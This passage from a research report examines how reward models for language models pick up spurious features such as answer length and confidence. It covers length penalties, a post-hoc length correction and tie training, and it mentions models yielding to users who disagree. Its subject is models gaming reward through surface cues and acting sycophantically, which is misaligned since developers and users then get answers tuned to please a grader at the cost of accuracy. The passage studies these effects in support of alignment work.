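| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

A plausible explanation is that caveats add length, so a model penalized for length drops them and sounds more confident. The 15-point drop on trivia is harder to interpret. The penalty may have shifted the model toward confident guessing, or it may have removed reasoning that helped it find the answer. A developer who looked only at length would have called the penalty a success. The penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to a user who disagreed.

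Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that adjusts rewards for length after training. Across five reward models, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of prompts. But this measure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favored shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a larger length bias than before. On math problems, all five favored longer answers. In one case, selecting answers with a corrected reward model lowered math accuracy by 3.6 points.

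Tie training is open to the same objection if the ties vary only one feature. Suppose that in population A the longer answer is also more confident in 75% of pairs, and that careless raters respond only to length. In the approximation of Moya and colleagues, the length weight is 0.48 and the confidence weight is zero. Adding one coin-toss tie per pair that varies only length reduces the length weight to 0.21 but raises the confidence weight to 0.14. With a very large number of such ties, the length weight falls almost to zero and the confidence weight rises to 0.24. The confidence weight rises because the votes still contain the length bias, and weighting confidence is now the lowest-loss way for the model to fit them.

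If the ties vary length and confidence together, in the same proportions as the original pairs, the length weight halves and the confidence weight stays at zero. Ties therefore work best when the two answers differ in every spurious feature that usually varies between answers. The hotel experiments met this condition because the researchers had created the irrelevant details and could change them all at once. BA-DPO's test with names examined what happens when the developer overlooks a spurious feature, but neither study of ties did. A similar test would leave one irrelevant hotel detail out of the ties and measure whether the model relies on it more.
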